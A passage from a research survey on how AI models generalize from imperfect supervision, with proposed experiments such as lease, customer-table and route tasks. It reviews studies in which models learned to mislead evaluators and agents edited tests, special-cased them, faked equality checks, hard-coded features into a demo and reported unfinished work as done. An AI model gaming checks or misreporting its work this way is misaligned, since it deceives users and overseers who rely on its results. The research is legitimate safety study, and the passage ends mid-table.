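The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent with the candidate answers and 64.5 percent with the divided tasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent when they saw its candidates, and on the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with Gemini's help. Accuracy rose on the items the models got right, which offset these losses in the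 overall average. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

Labels from supervisors who had this kind of help would be hard to use in a test of what students learn. If the assistant and the student are similar models, the labels will contain errors that the student already favored because of its pretraining. A student that repeats such an error could be modeling its supervisors or keeping its original answer. A test of intent generalization should therefore use judgments that people made without a model's help.

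### Training on the judgments of hurried people

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), did train students on imperfect human judgment. The students were models with seven billion parameters that answered questions about QuALITY stories and wrote short programs. The team measured how often people approved the students' work and how often it was correct, both before and after reinforcement learning.

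For the stories, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, people in a pilot study usually ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). Then 35 people judged the answers and ten computing or engineering students judged the programs, without knowing whether the work came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

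| | Stories, reward from judgments of similar answers | Stories, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Human judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

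Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Each story question had two options, so people who guessed would have been wrong half the time, but after the model was trained on judgments of similar answers, people were wrong more often than that. Reduced effort does not explain the result for programs, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

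The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though training had not included those tests. The programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on tests. Correctness improved when the team rewarded it directly, so the models could have learned to do better, but the imperfect reward didn't lead them to.

Of the studies with people, this one comes closest to showing what a student does beyond its supervisors' competence, and the student did not follow their intent. It behaved as a supervisor modeler would, but it could have done so without representing human judgment, because reinforcement learning favored programs that passed simple tests, and such programs tend to pass the simple tests that people write. The models were also small, even for 2024. A larger model may have a much better idea of what a correct program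 is, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation of models. Wen and colleagues also did not train a student on equally inaccurate labels of another kind, so their results don't show whether human errors do more harm than other errors.

### An intent that the user cannot fully state

In all these experiments the task had a correct answer, and the supervisor wanted that answer. Testing whether a model follows instructions is harder because the experimenter must also know what the person giving the instructions wants.

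In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) fixed the user's intent in advance. They had a language model write a requirements document for each of a set of real websites, describing what the site should do, and treated that document as what the user wanted. The user's opening request was much vaguer, such as a wish to build a platform for sharing recipes. The model under test questioned the user and then wrote its own requirements document. Its score was the share of the original requirements that this document satisfied.

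Their method divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know", and each reply affects which questions come next. Over 37 test cases, GPT-5 scored 0.670 with this method and 0.503 after an ordinary conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved less, from 0.565 to 0.618, and scored 0.597 when it wrote the document with no conversation.

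Almost all of the users were simulated by a second language model, which was given the full requirements, and a third model did the scoring. The one real non-expert worked through ten cases, and scores rose there too as the conversation continued. These scores don't measure intent generalization, which would require the model to act correctly on something the user never told it. Once a user answers a question, that requirement becomes part of the instruction, so a high score means that the questions brought out what the user wanted.

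Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, rewarding it only for avoiding questions the simulated user didn't care about. A non-expert can judge this without understanding the finished document. The average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When the reward also included how well the results matched the original requirements, the score reached 0.559. Feedback that a non-expert could give therefore produced a little over a quarter of the improvement achieved with the fuller reward, on one set of simulated users.

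### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some tasks, no single expert can supply the answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each question has K possible answers and there is one specialist for each. For every question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option, chosen at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is A, it is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions. When it is wrong, the specialist has ruled out its particular answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The share q of questions on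 which the model avoids the option ruled out is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If each question has four options and a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90 percent of questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 percent.

Each of these labels carries less information than a correct answer, so matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For a model with 70 percent accuracy on questions with four options, that is almost four times as many. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it is 71 times as many. In one of the study's tests, which was close to the second case, a model assigned Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. Its estimated accuracy was 19 percent from ordinary labels and 11 percent from the ruled-out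 options, with a standard deviation of about 16 points within a run.

Yin and colleagues made their labels from answers they already had, so no specialist has tried the procedure. It assumes that specialists never err within their own fields and that the fields don't overlap. The procedure could help score a student on work that spans several professions, but it mainly gives an average score. For most of the student's mistakes, the specialist would have ruled out an option the student didn't choose, so the experimenter wouldn't know the student was wrong. That makes it hard to tell which supervisor errors the student repeated.

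### A test with unaided human labels

None of these studies trains a student on people's unaided judgments about whether instructions were followed and then compares it with students that had other supervisors, although the components for such an experiment exist. Suppose a tenant asks a model, "Shorten this lease without changing what I owe." One response is short and clear and keeps every sum and date, but it drops a definition, which makes the tenant responsible for structural repairs. The other keeps the definition and is slightly longer. People without legal training will tend to prefer the shorter lease, and a lawyer will prefer the longer one. The experiment would need many such pairs, and also pairs that non-experts can judge correctly.

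The experimenters should record the intent before anyone sees a response, because people may revise what they say they wanted to match what they got. An interviewer would ask the tenant what the shorter lease is for, what would make it useless and what may change. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the experimenters should treat "don't care" and "don't know" differently. If the tenant doesn't care about something, the student is free to decide it. If the tenant doesn't know whether a definition matters, a lawyer can explain the consequence and ask whether the tenant would accept it. The lawyer then turns the replies into a checklist, which the tenant approves and the experimenters lock.

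Other non-experts would supply the training labels, since the tenant has now had a lawyer's help. They should see the tenant's stated purpose, so that their errors come from being unable to judge the lease rather than from misunderstanding what the tenant wanted. They would choose the better response in each pair without help from a model or an expert. The student's training data would contain only the instructions, the pairs of responses and the labels.

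The experimenters would train three copies of the same student:

- one on the non-experts' labels,
- one on experts' labels for the same pairs, which gives the strong ceiling,
- one on labels from a small model that is as accurate as the non-experts.

The experimenters would also test the student before training, with a good prompt, to see which answers it already favored. The copy trained on the small model's labels serves as a control, because inaccurate labels from any source can harm a student. If the non-experts and the small model make the same number of errors, any difference between their students must come from which errors they make and how easily a student can learn those errors.

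The experimenters should match the small model's accuracy to the non-experts' separately on easy and hard pairs, using a different small model for each if necessary. Matching only overall accuracy is not enough for this comparison. If half the pairs are hard, non-experts who are right on 95 percent of the easy pairs and 45 percent of the hard ones have the same overall accuracy as a small model that is right on 70 percent of both. But the student trained on the non-experts' labels would learn from much worse labels on the hard pairs.

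The most informative test pairs are those that a fresh group of non-experts mostly gets wrong. Suppose there are 150 such pairs, and the copy trained on experts' labels chooses the wrong response on 20 percent of them, the copy trained on the small model's labels on 35 percent, and the copy trained on non-experts' labels on 60 percent. The 25-point gap between the last two would be evidence that the copy trained on non-experts' labels had learned specifically human errors. If that copy were also wrong on 35 percent, human errors would have done no more harm than the small model's. With 150 pairs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 points, and variation between training runs would add to that.

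A student's choice between two responses is easier to score than a response it writes, but testing only choices leaves out the pressure that reinforcement learning applied in the 2024 study. A student that chooses well between two leases might still learn to write leases that only look right if it is rewarded for approval. The experimenters could use each trained copy as a reward model, train a writer against it, and have experts score a smaller sample of the writer's responses.

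### Expert disagreement and cost

Experts would have to score responses without knowing which student produced them, and they will sometimes disagree. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the confirmation bias study, collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, with experts' notes on the errors. In 34 percent of the flawed medical solutions, a single clinician identified the error described in the notes. The best AI model did so in 80 percent. In one coding task, expert programmers examined arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons, and they found the recorded fault only 26 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement came from the material itself. The annotators marked only 222 of 319 medical items as reliable enough to use.

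A single expert is therefore a poor source of ground truth, and on some tasks is no longer better than the model. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. A sandwiching experiment with a current model needs either a task on which experts still do better or experts with advantages the model lacks. Those advantages could be several independent opinions, much more time, or facts the experimenter withholds from the student. The combined judgment of three surgical experts identified 85 percent of the recorded errors, about as many as the best model, which identified 82 percent.

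In the lease experiment, two lawyers should score every pair independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The lawyers can disagree about the law, such as who would pay for a repair, or about whether the tenant would mind. The locked checklist should settle most disputes about what the tenant wanted. The experimenters should separately report any pairs on which the lawyers still disagree about the law. Removing these pairs would make the test easier, because they are likely to be among the hardest.

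Expert time would be most of the cost. Suppose the experiment uses 1,000 training pairs and 300 test pairs, and non-experts take ten minutes per judgment while experts take half an hour. At $20 an hour, the minimum that Surge AI paid in the 2022 study, one non-expert label for each training pair and five for each test pair would cost about $8,300. If lawyers charge $150 an hour, one label from them for each training pair would cost $75,000, and two for each test pair would cost another $45,000. Interviews and third opinions would add to this. Scoring newly written leases would cost more than using fixed pairs, because the lawyers would have to read every student's response, whereas one set of expert judgments on fixed pairs can be used for all the students.

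### Weak models in place of non-experts

To avoid these costs, researchers can give the non-expert's role to a weak model, which is called artificial sandwiching. They can then test a new form of help in hours, whereas recruiting people and running a study takes weeks. They can also use any task that some weak model fails, including tasks that are easy for most people. Recchia and colleagues designed the *FindTheFlaws* collection partly for this purpose. On several of its tasks, one model clearly does better than a weaker one but worse than either the experts or the best model, as sandwiching requires.

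The substitution works less well for testing whether help improves judgment. A weak model and a stronger one from the same family may differ only in ability, in which case the weak model does best by accepting the strong one's answer without supervising it at all. To make checking worthwhile, researchers have to give the strong model a reason to mislead, for instance by assigning it the wrong side of a debate. This designed conflict may differ from the ways a model departs from what people want. Researchers also gain no experience of working with human supervisors, who get tired, misread instructions and trust confident answers.

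Replacing human supervisors with a small model removes part of what an experiment on learning from supervisors is meant to measure. The small model's labels contain no human errors, so they cannot show whether a student would learn human errors more readily than a small model's. Researchers can still run the whole procedure with a small model before they pay any lawyers, to find pairs whose length or style gives away the answer and to estimate how many pairs they need.

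## Instruction sets whose literal and intended readings differ only on hard cases

In most of the experiments above, the supervisor wanted the correct answer, so a student could not go wrong by taking an instruction too literally. To test for that fault, the literal and intended readings must give the same output on every training item, which the supervisor can check, and different outputs on the held-out test items, which the supervisor cannot check. The experimenter trains a student on the training items and sees which reading it follows on the test items.

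### Building the set

Suppose a shop wants to mail one catalog to each customer and gives a model an instruction much like the clinic manager's: "Remove duplicate customer records." Each training table has about ten rows, so the supervisor can check it in a minute. Some tables contain an exact copy of a row, but none lists the same customer under two spellings. Under both the literal and the intended reading, the model should remove only the exact copies.

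The test tables have thousands of rows. One customer appears in three rows, as Katarzyna Nowak, Kasia Nowak and K. Novak, with the same phone number and delivery address. The shop would want to send her one catalog, so the intended reading keeps one row. No two of these rows are identical, so the literal reading keeps all three.

This customer, like the woman with two surnames in the clinic's list, does not distinguish a model that follows the literal reading from one that models its supervisor, because a supervisor scrolling through thousands of rows would probably not connect Kasia with Katarzyna. The set therefore needs a third kind of item, on which the supervisor's likely verdict differs from both readings. For example, a father and son, both named Jan Nowak, live at the same address but have different phone numbers and dates of birth. Both men should stay in the table under either reading,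 but a supervisor who sorts it by name and compares addresses would probably think one was a duplicate.

Some students might also give the intended answer for the wrong reason. A student that removes anything that looks similar would merge the three Nowak rows correctly without considering the shop's purpose. To catch this, the experimenter can include two identical rows and attach an order list showing that they belong to different people. A student following the intended reading would keep both rows, even though the literal reading calls for removing one.

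| Rows in a long table | Intended reading | Literal reading | Supervisor's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, as in training | remove one | remove one | remove one |
| One customer under three spellings | keep one | keep three | keep three |
| Father and son with the same name and address | keep both | keep both | remove one |
| Identical rows for two people, with an order list that shows this | keep both | remove one | remove one |

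The exact copies in the long tables are a control. If a student misses those as well, the length of the table is the problem. The experimenter also needs a ceiling model that does well on the long tables. If that model cannot match the spellings either, the student's failure to merge them shows only that the task was too hard.

The last column of the table is a guess until people like the supervisor have judged the long tables. They are likely to miss some violations and reject some correct tables, as AI agents do in the same role. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents that wrote automatic checks from written specifications. The checks missed a violation on 18 to 35 percent of the 291 tasks and rejected correct work on 15 to 27 percent. A supervisor who misses Kasia Nowak makes the first kind of mistake, and one who rejects a table because it lists both father and son makes the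 second.

### Why more training data does not help

As with the clinic's exact copies, short tables cannot show which reading the student has learned, however many there are, because every label has a likelihood ratio of 1. How the student handles the three Nowak rows must depend on something other than those tables, such as its pretraining or a tendency of the training method to find some rules sooner than others.

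A result from one instruction is hard to generalize because it might reflect only how people on the internet use a word such as "duplicate". A useful set needs many instructions whose wording and purpose differ in various ways. Another candidate is "Book the cheapest flight". In the training items, the cheapest flight is also convenient. In the test items, it requires a transit visa that the traveler cannot get in time, and the supervisor would not know this.

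### GENIES

The nearest existing test is GENIES (Clymer et al., 2023), which included the request to name an animal that barks. It contains 69 distribution shifts, each a pair of datasets that differ in some chosen way. The student models trained on the first dataset, the source, and were tested on the second, the target. They were reward models, which had to pick the response that better followed an instruction. The main one was LLaMA-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

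Some shifts made the target very different from the source, such as from programming to history, from easy to hard, or from English to Spanish. Others tested for a particular wrong rule, such as preferring shorter responses or responses that sound like a person.

Clymer and colleagues scored each shift with two measures:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the student's accuracy on the target after training on the source. T estimates what the model is capable of, and is usually its accuracy after training on up to 650 examples from the target itself. Z is the accuracy of the untrained model, which picks the response it finds more probable. For a response r with n tokens (words or pieces of words), the team measured this as the average log probability

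L(r) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | instruction and earlier tokens).

If a student scores 60 percent after training on the source, the untrained model scores 50 percent and the model trained on the target scores 80 percent, elicitation is 0.75 (60/80) but differential elicitation is only 0.125 (10/80). Elicitation alone can make a student look better than it is, because guessing between two responses gives an elicitation of at least 0.5. The target-trained model's score has the same role as the strong ceiling in performance gap recovered (PGR), but the baseline is the untrained student instead of a weak supervisor.

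Students often did very well across subjects. After training only on Python programming, LLaMA-30B judged 84 percent of US history items correctly, an elicitation of 0.87. After training on ordinary Python, it reached 0.96 on programs in an altered version of the language. These results suggest a student that has learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The probing items show otherwise:

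| Training data | Test items | Untrained | Trained on source | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Instructions to give a wrong answer | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that lead people into a typical error | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that tempt a model to mimic the user | 52% | 94% | 97% |

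After training on mathematics, the student scored at chance on items that offered a reward for disobeying, although the same model could learn to get 92 percent of them right. Training on pattern puzzles nearly eliminated the student's mimicry of the user, but made it choose the typical human error far more often than the untrained model did. The puzzles therefore had not taught it to follow instructions in general.

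The pretraining prior explains part of the pattern. Across the target items, the trained student gave the correct answer 66 percent of the time and agreed with the untrained model 70 percent of the time. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the student had learned to pick the more probable response because this usually worked in training. If so, the student should have shared more errors with the untrained model when that shortcut worked better on the source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that the student more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though their evidence is weak.

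A further test used source data on which the untrained model did worse than chance. The untrained model's accuracy on the target then no longer predicted the trained student's accuracy. These datasets were narrow, which may account for some of the change. Still, it would be sensible to include some tables in the shop's training data on which a common habit gives the wrong answer. For example, a few short tables could contain a couple who share an email address, like the couple in the clinic's list. The supervisor can judge these tables, and the literal and intended readings still agree on them.

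Clymer and colleagues built the benchmark from 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, and compared seven methods on it. Mass Mean Shift did best. It averages the model's internal activity over good responses, subtracts the average over bad ones, and classifies new responses by whether the activity they produce points in the resulting direction. Its differential elicitation averaged 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and a maximum possible 48 percent. On 6 of the 15 shifts, it was close to chance or worse.

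For most of the shifts the team examined, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with correctly labeled target examples completely changed the student's behavior. The exception was a shift in which the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. There the student still preferred short responses even when a tenth of its training examples came from the target. In the shop's case, an expert's labels on a few long tables might be enough to teach the intended reading, but an experimenter would have to check.

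Results from smaller models predicted those from larger ones fairly well. Across the 69 shifts, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning correlated with LLaMA-30B's at 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.95 for a 13-billion-parameter model. A pilot on a small model could therefore show which items are worth testing on a larger student, at least within this tenfold range of sizes. Larger models transferred better across subjects but were on average no better on the probing items, and their errors overlapped more with those of the untrained model. All of these models are far less capable than current ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what a student would do today.

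GENIES cannot show whether a model follows the literal or the intended reading of an instruction. Clymer and colleagues counted a response as failing only if it egregiously violated the instruction on any commonsense interpretation, so both readings favor the same response on most items. For example, an instruction that forbids capital letters forbids them on either reading, regardless of any reward the prompt mentions. The benchmark instead tests whether a model follows the instruction, on either reading, or falls back on its pretraining prior. People can judge nearly all of the items, so the benchmark simulates limited supervision by withholding labels.

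### Coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification

Tests on newer models mostly use programming, where part of the supervision is automatic. A unit test compares a piece of code's output with an expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with another. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the specification. The main instructions told agents to put the specification first and to stop if they found a faulty test.

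GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests conflicted. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value, or created objects that compared as equal to anything.

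Pass rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, each passed more than 85 percent of the puzzles with conflicting tests when the prompt told them to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. The prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests, so they were not just following its wording. When it also told them to stop and explain any faulty test, the rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. Giving GPT-5 the option to hand the task to a human cut its rate on the software projects with conflicting tests from 54 to 9 percent.

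In ImpossibleBench's tasks, the literal and intended readings both favor the specification. The faulty test conflicts with both readings and acts as a supervisor with a known error, so the benchmark is closer to a measure of supervisor modeling. The agent can also see this conflict, whereas an agent working beyond its supervisor's competence might have no sign that the supervisor is wrong.

The benchmark's scoring also has a weakness. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that it puts an honest failure and a deliberate stop in the same category. Both get a cheating rate of zero, even though an agent that reports the faulty test is doing what the user would want, while one that cannot write the program has shown nothing about its intentions.

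In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used a similar coding task and settings outside programming. In one, a customer service agent has to send customers a link for rating its work, and they measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the agent can either report this or invent an answer that passes a loose format check. Every model they tested exploited such opportunities at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

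The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards models largely through automatic checks. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This suggests that training against checks can teach a model to satisfy them even in unfamiliar tasks. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because the models made less progress on the complicated tasks before this training and so had fewer chances to exploit them.

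Newer models do better on these tests. *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5 percent, or 20.0 percent with a prompt that discourages cheating. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0 percent without the prompt and 37.5 percent with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

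A low failure rate is harder to interpret if the developer has trained the model on similar tasks, because those tasks are then within the supervisor's competence. After publication, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training. The revised card also says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. To measure intent generalization, an experimenter needs kinds of conflict between literal and intended readings that the developer has not trained the model on.

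Such conflicts also occur by accident. *SpecGuard* (2026) collected 22 from recent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its method translates a task's description into a formal specification without looking at the tests, then tries to prove that no program could both meet the specification and pass the tests. Experimenters could use such proofs to confirm that their altered tasks are impossible, although a specification can also miss what its author meant.

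### Tests that cover only part of the request

A test suite can be free of errors and still leave out much of what the user wants. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features in ways the written specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is the gap

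Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

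In SpecBench, a model could follow either of two rules, meeting the specification or passing the visible tests, and these differ only on cases the visible tests don't cover. An instruction set that separates literal from intended readings needs the same structure. But SpecBench does not separate those readings, because its specification states every requirement and so means the same thing on both.

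Zhao and colleagues interpret the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the tests instead of doing the task. But an agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would produce the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which differences in ability explain at least as well as reward hacking does. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. For the other cases, the study lacks a strong ceiling for comparison, such as the same agent's score when it can run the hidden tests while it works.

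Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, came closer to separating ability from choice. They asked two agents to take an interactive table written for one web framework and rebuild it as a reusable library for another. The original program was the specification, so nobody had to interpret a written description of the table's behavior. A suite of 222 tests compared the new table's behavior with the original's, using a demonstration page that was supposed to call the library.

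In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had written at least one of the four main features directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered no library but described the job as done.

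To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one run by an agent based on GPT-5.5, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed without the library's resizing code. In another run, where an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had used its library properly, 12 of the 29 failed.

Both agents built a library in the runs without tests, so inability does not explain its absence in the runs with tests. The instructions explicitly asked for reusable parts, so here too the literal and intended readings agree, and both differ from what was checked. The study covers one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behavior is.

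### Requests that leave something unsaid

The literal and intended readings differ when a request relies on things the user didn't say. Current models often handle such requests well in conversation. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models approach human performance on selected benchmarks of indirect meaning, while smaller ones often default to literal interpretations.

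Acting on an unstated requirement seems harder. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as assistants on a simulated phone in 205 scenarios. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space. Deleting the largest old files meets the literal request, but the user would not want to lose active projects or files without a backup. The assistant can check which files these are. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios.

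The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed, so that figure is not an estimate for ordinary requests. A failure also has two possible causes, which researchers could distinguish from the record of the assistant's actions. An assistant that never looks at the backups may have overlooked the risk, whereas one that sees there is no backup and deletes the file anyway has followed the literal reading.

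In these scenarios, the literal and intended readings differ even in cases that supervisors can check. A supervisor could easily see that the assistant had deleted a file without a backup, and a developer could have trained the model on many similar cases. The test measures how well a model infers unstated requirements, whether or not its supervisors taught it to.

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made six versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. They scored every version against the complete task. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was vague or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were vague or missing, it fell by only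 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Much of the apparent evidence that agents read instructions literally may not be strong. In one version of a scheduling task, the researchers removed the request's ban on accessing certain material. An agent that then accesses the material has violated the original intent, but it may have had no way to know that. A violation counts as a failure to follow intent only if the agent could have foreseen it from the information it had.

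Agents could also ask questions. Huang and colleagues did not answer them, but estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have helped agents finish some incomplete work but would not have prevented most constraint violations. This is probably because agents seldom asked before breaking a rule they had not seen.

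As in *Implicit Intelligence*, a supervisor could check the reduced tasks, and the models had whatever training their developers had given them. GENIES controls what a student learns from but does not separate the literal and intended readings, while tests of unstated requirements can separate them but do not control the training. None of these experiments does both, so it is still an open question how a student chooses between the readings after training only on cases where they agree.

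### Fixing the intended reading in advance

People disagree about what an instruction meant, and they may disagree most on the hard cases that the test depends on. If the intended reading of those cases is unclear, a student cannot be wrong to choose another one. Existing benchmarks give this objection some support. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, to be broken. The faults included underspecified and misleading prompts.

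Faulty items on that scale would weaken a test without making it useless. Suppose again that a sound item has a likelihood ratio of 9, because a student following the intended reading gives the intended answer nine times in ten and one following the literal reading does so once in ten. Suppose also that 30 percent of items have a recorded answer no better than a coin toss. The first student then matches the record with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and the second with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The ratio falls to about 3.5 per item. The damage would be worse if the faults were systematic, for instance if the recorded answers on faulty items usually matched the literal reading.

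Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by deciding what the person wants before writing the instruction. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a very detailed description of an image and deletes some details, so the experimenters know exactly what the shortened request leaves out. AM-Bench uses a similar method.

The student must have a fair chance of working out what the experimenter will count as correct. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, defines a hidden requirement as recoverable if the assistant can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or learn it by asking a focused question. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, scores each removable piece by how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The information left out of a literal-versus-intended set should be critical, and the student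 should be able to recover it.

In the shop example, every table, short or long, could come with a note that the shop is preparing a catalog mailing. With that note, the matching phone numbers and addresses give the student enough evidence to merge the three Nowak rows. Before the experiment, independent readers with plenty of time would see exactly what the student will see and say which rows the shop would want to keep. The experimenter would use only items on which nearly all of them agree with the recorded answer. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter similarly kept a scenario only when its reviewers were unanimous. The readers would have to be experts when the answer depends on specialist knowledge, as in the lease example.

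Selecting for agreement removes items on which the shop's wishes are uncertain, such as a married couple with separate accounts at one address, who might want one catalog or two. The shop would probably want the model to ask about these. The experimenter can keep them in a separate group and record in advance that asking is the intended response. A student that asked about every pair of rows would get all of these right, so the experimenter should penalize questions about the clear items.

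## Synthetic tasks whose correct answers can be computed

For some tasks, a program can compute the correct answer. Other tasks need people to settle it, such as several independent readers for what a shop wants done with its customer table, or lawyers for what a lease requires. When a program computes the answers, the experimenter can make items as hard as the test requires and still know every answer. The supervisor can also be a program, with a fault the experimenter has written into it, so the experimenter knows how it would judge a hard item. The experimenter can generate any number of new items at random, which the student cannot have seen in its pretraining text.

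An experiment with thousands of generated items can detect much smaller differences. Chance could easily produce an 11-point gap with the lease experiment's 150 test pairs, but only about a 1.4-point gap with 10,000 generated items. Results still vary between training runs, and the experimenter can average out that variation only by training several copies of each student.

### Finding a route on a map

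Suppose a courier company gives a model a street map and the instruction "Find the shortest route from the depot to the customer." Every map comes with a note that the courier is carrying a hot meal. The map shows each street's length, driving time and any one-way restriction. Mathematicians call such a map a graph and its junctions nodes.

The company wants the meal to arrive as soon as possible, so the intended answer is the quickest legal route. Read literally, "shortest" refers to distance, and the answer is the legal route with the fewest kilometers. The supervisor also looks for the quickest route, but it ignores one-way streets when a map has more than ten junctions. A student that models its supervisor would do the same. Many textbook exercises use graphs without lengths, where the shortest path is the one with the fewest links, so suppose that the pretraining prior is a tendency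 to choose the legal route with the fewest streets.

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, can compute all four answers. It finds the route with the lowest total of a chosen quantity by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest total so far. The experimenter only has to change the quantity (minutes, kilometers or number of streets) and, for the supervisor's answer on large maps, treat every street as two-way.

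Here are the possible routes on a map with six junctions, where S is the depot and T the customer:

| Route | Streets | Length | Time | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-A-T | 2 | 3 km | 6 min | yes |
| S-B-T | 2 | 2 km | 4 min | no |
| S-C-D-T | 3 | 4 km | 8 min | yes |

Traffic moves at the same speed on every street, so the quickest legal route is also the shortest. The supervisor notices the one-way street on the route through B. All four rules therefore give S-A-T. On a map with eleven junctions and different speeds, each rule selects a different route:

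| Route | Streets | Length | Time | Legal | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
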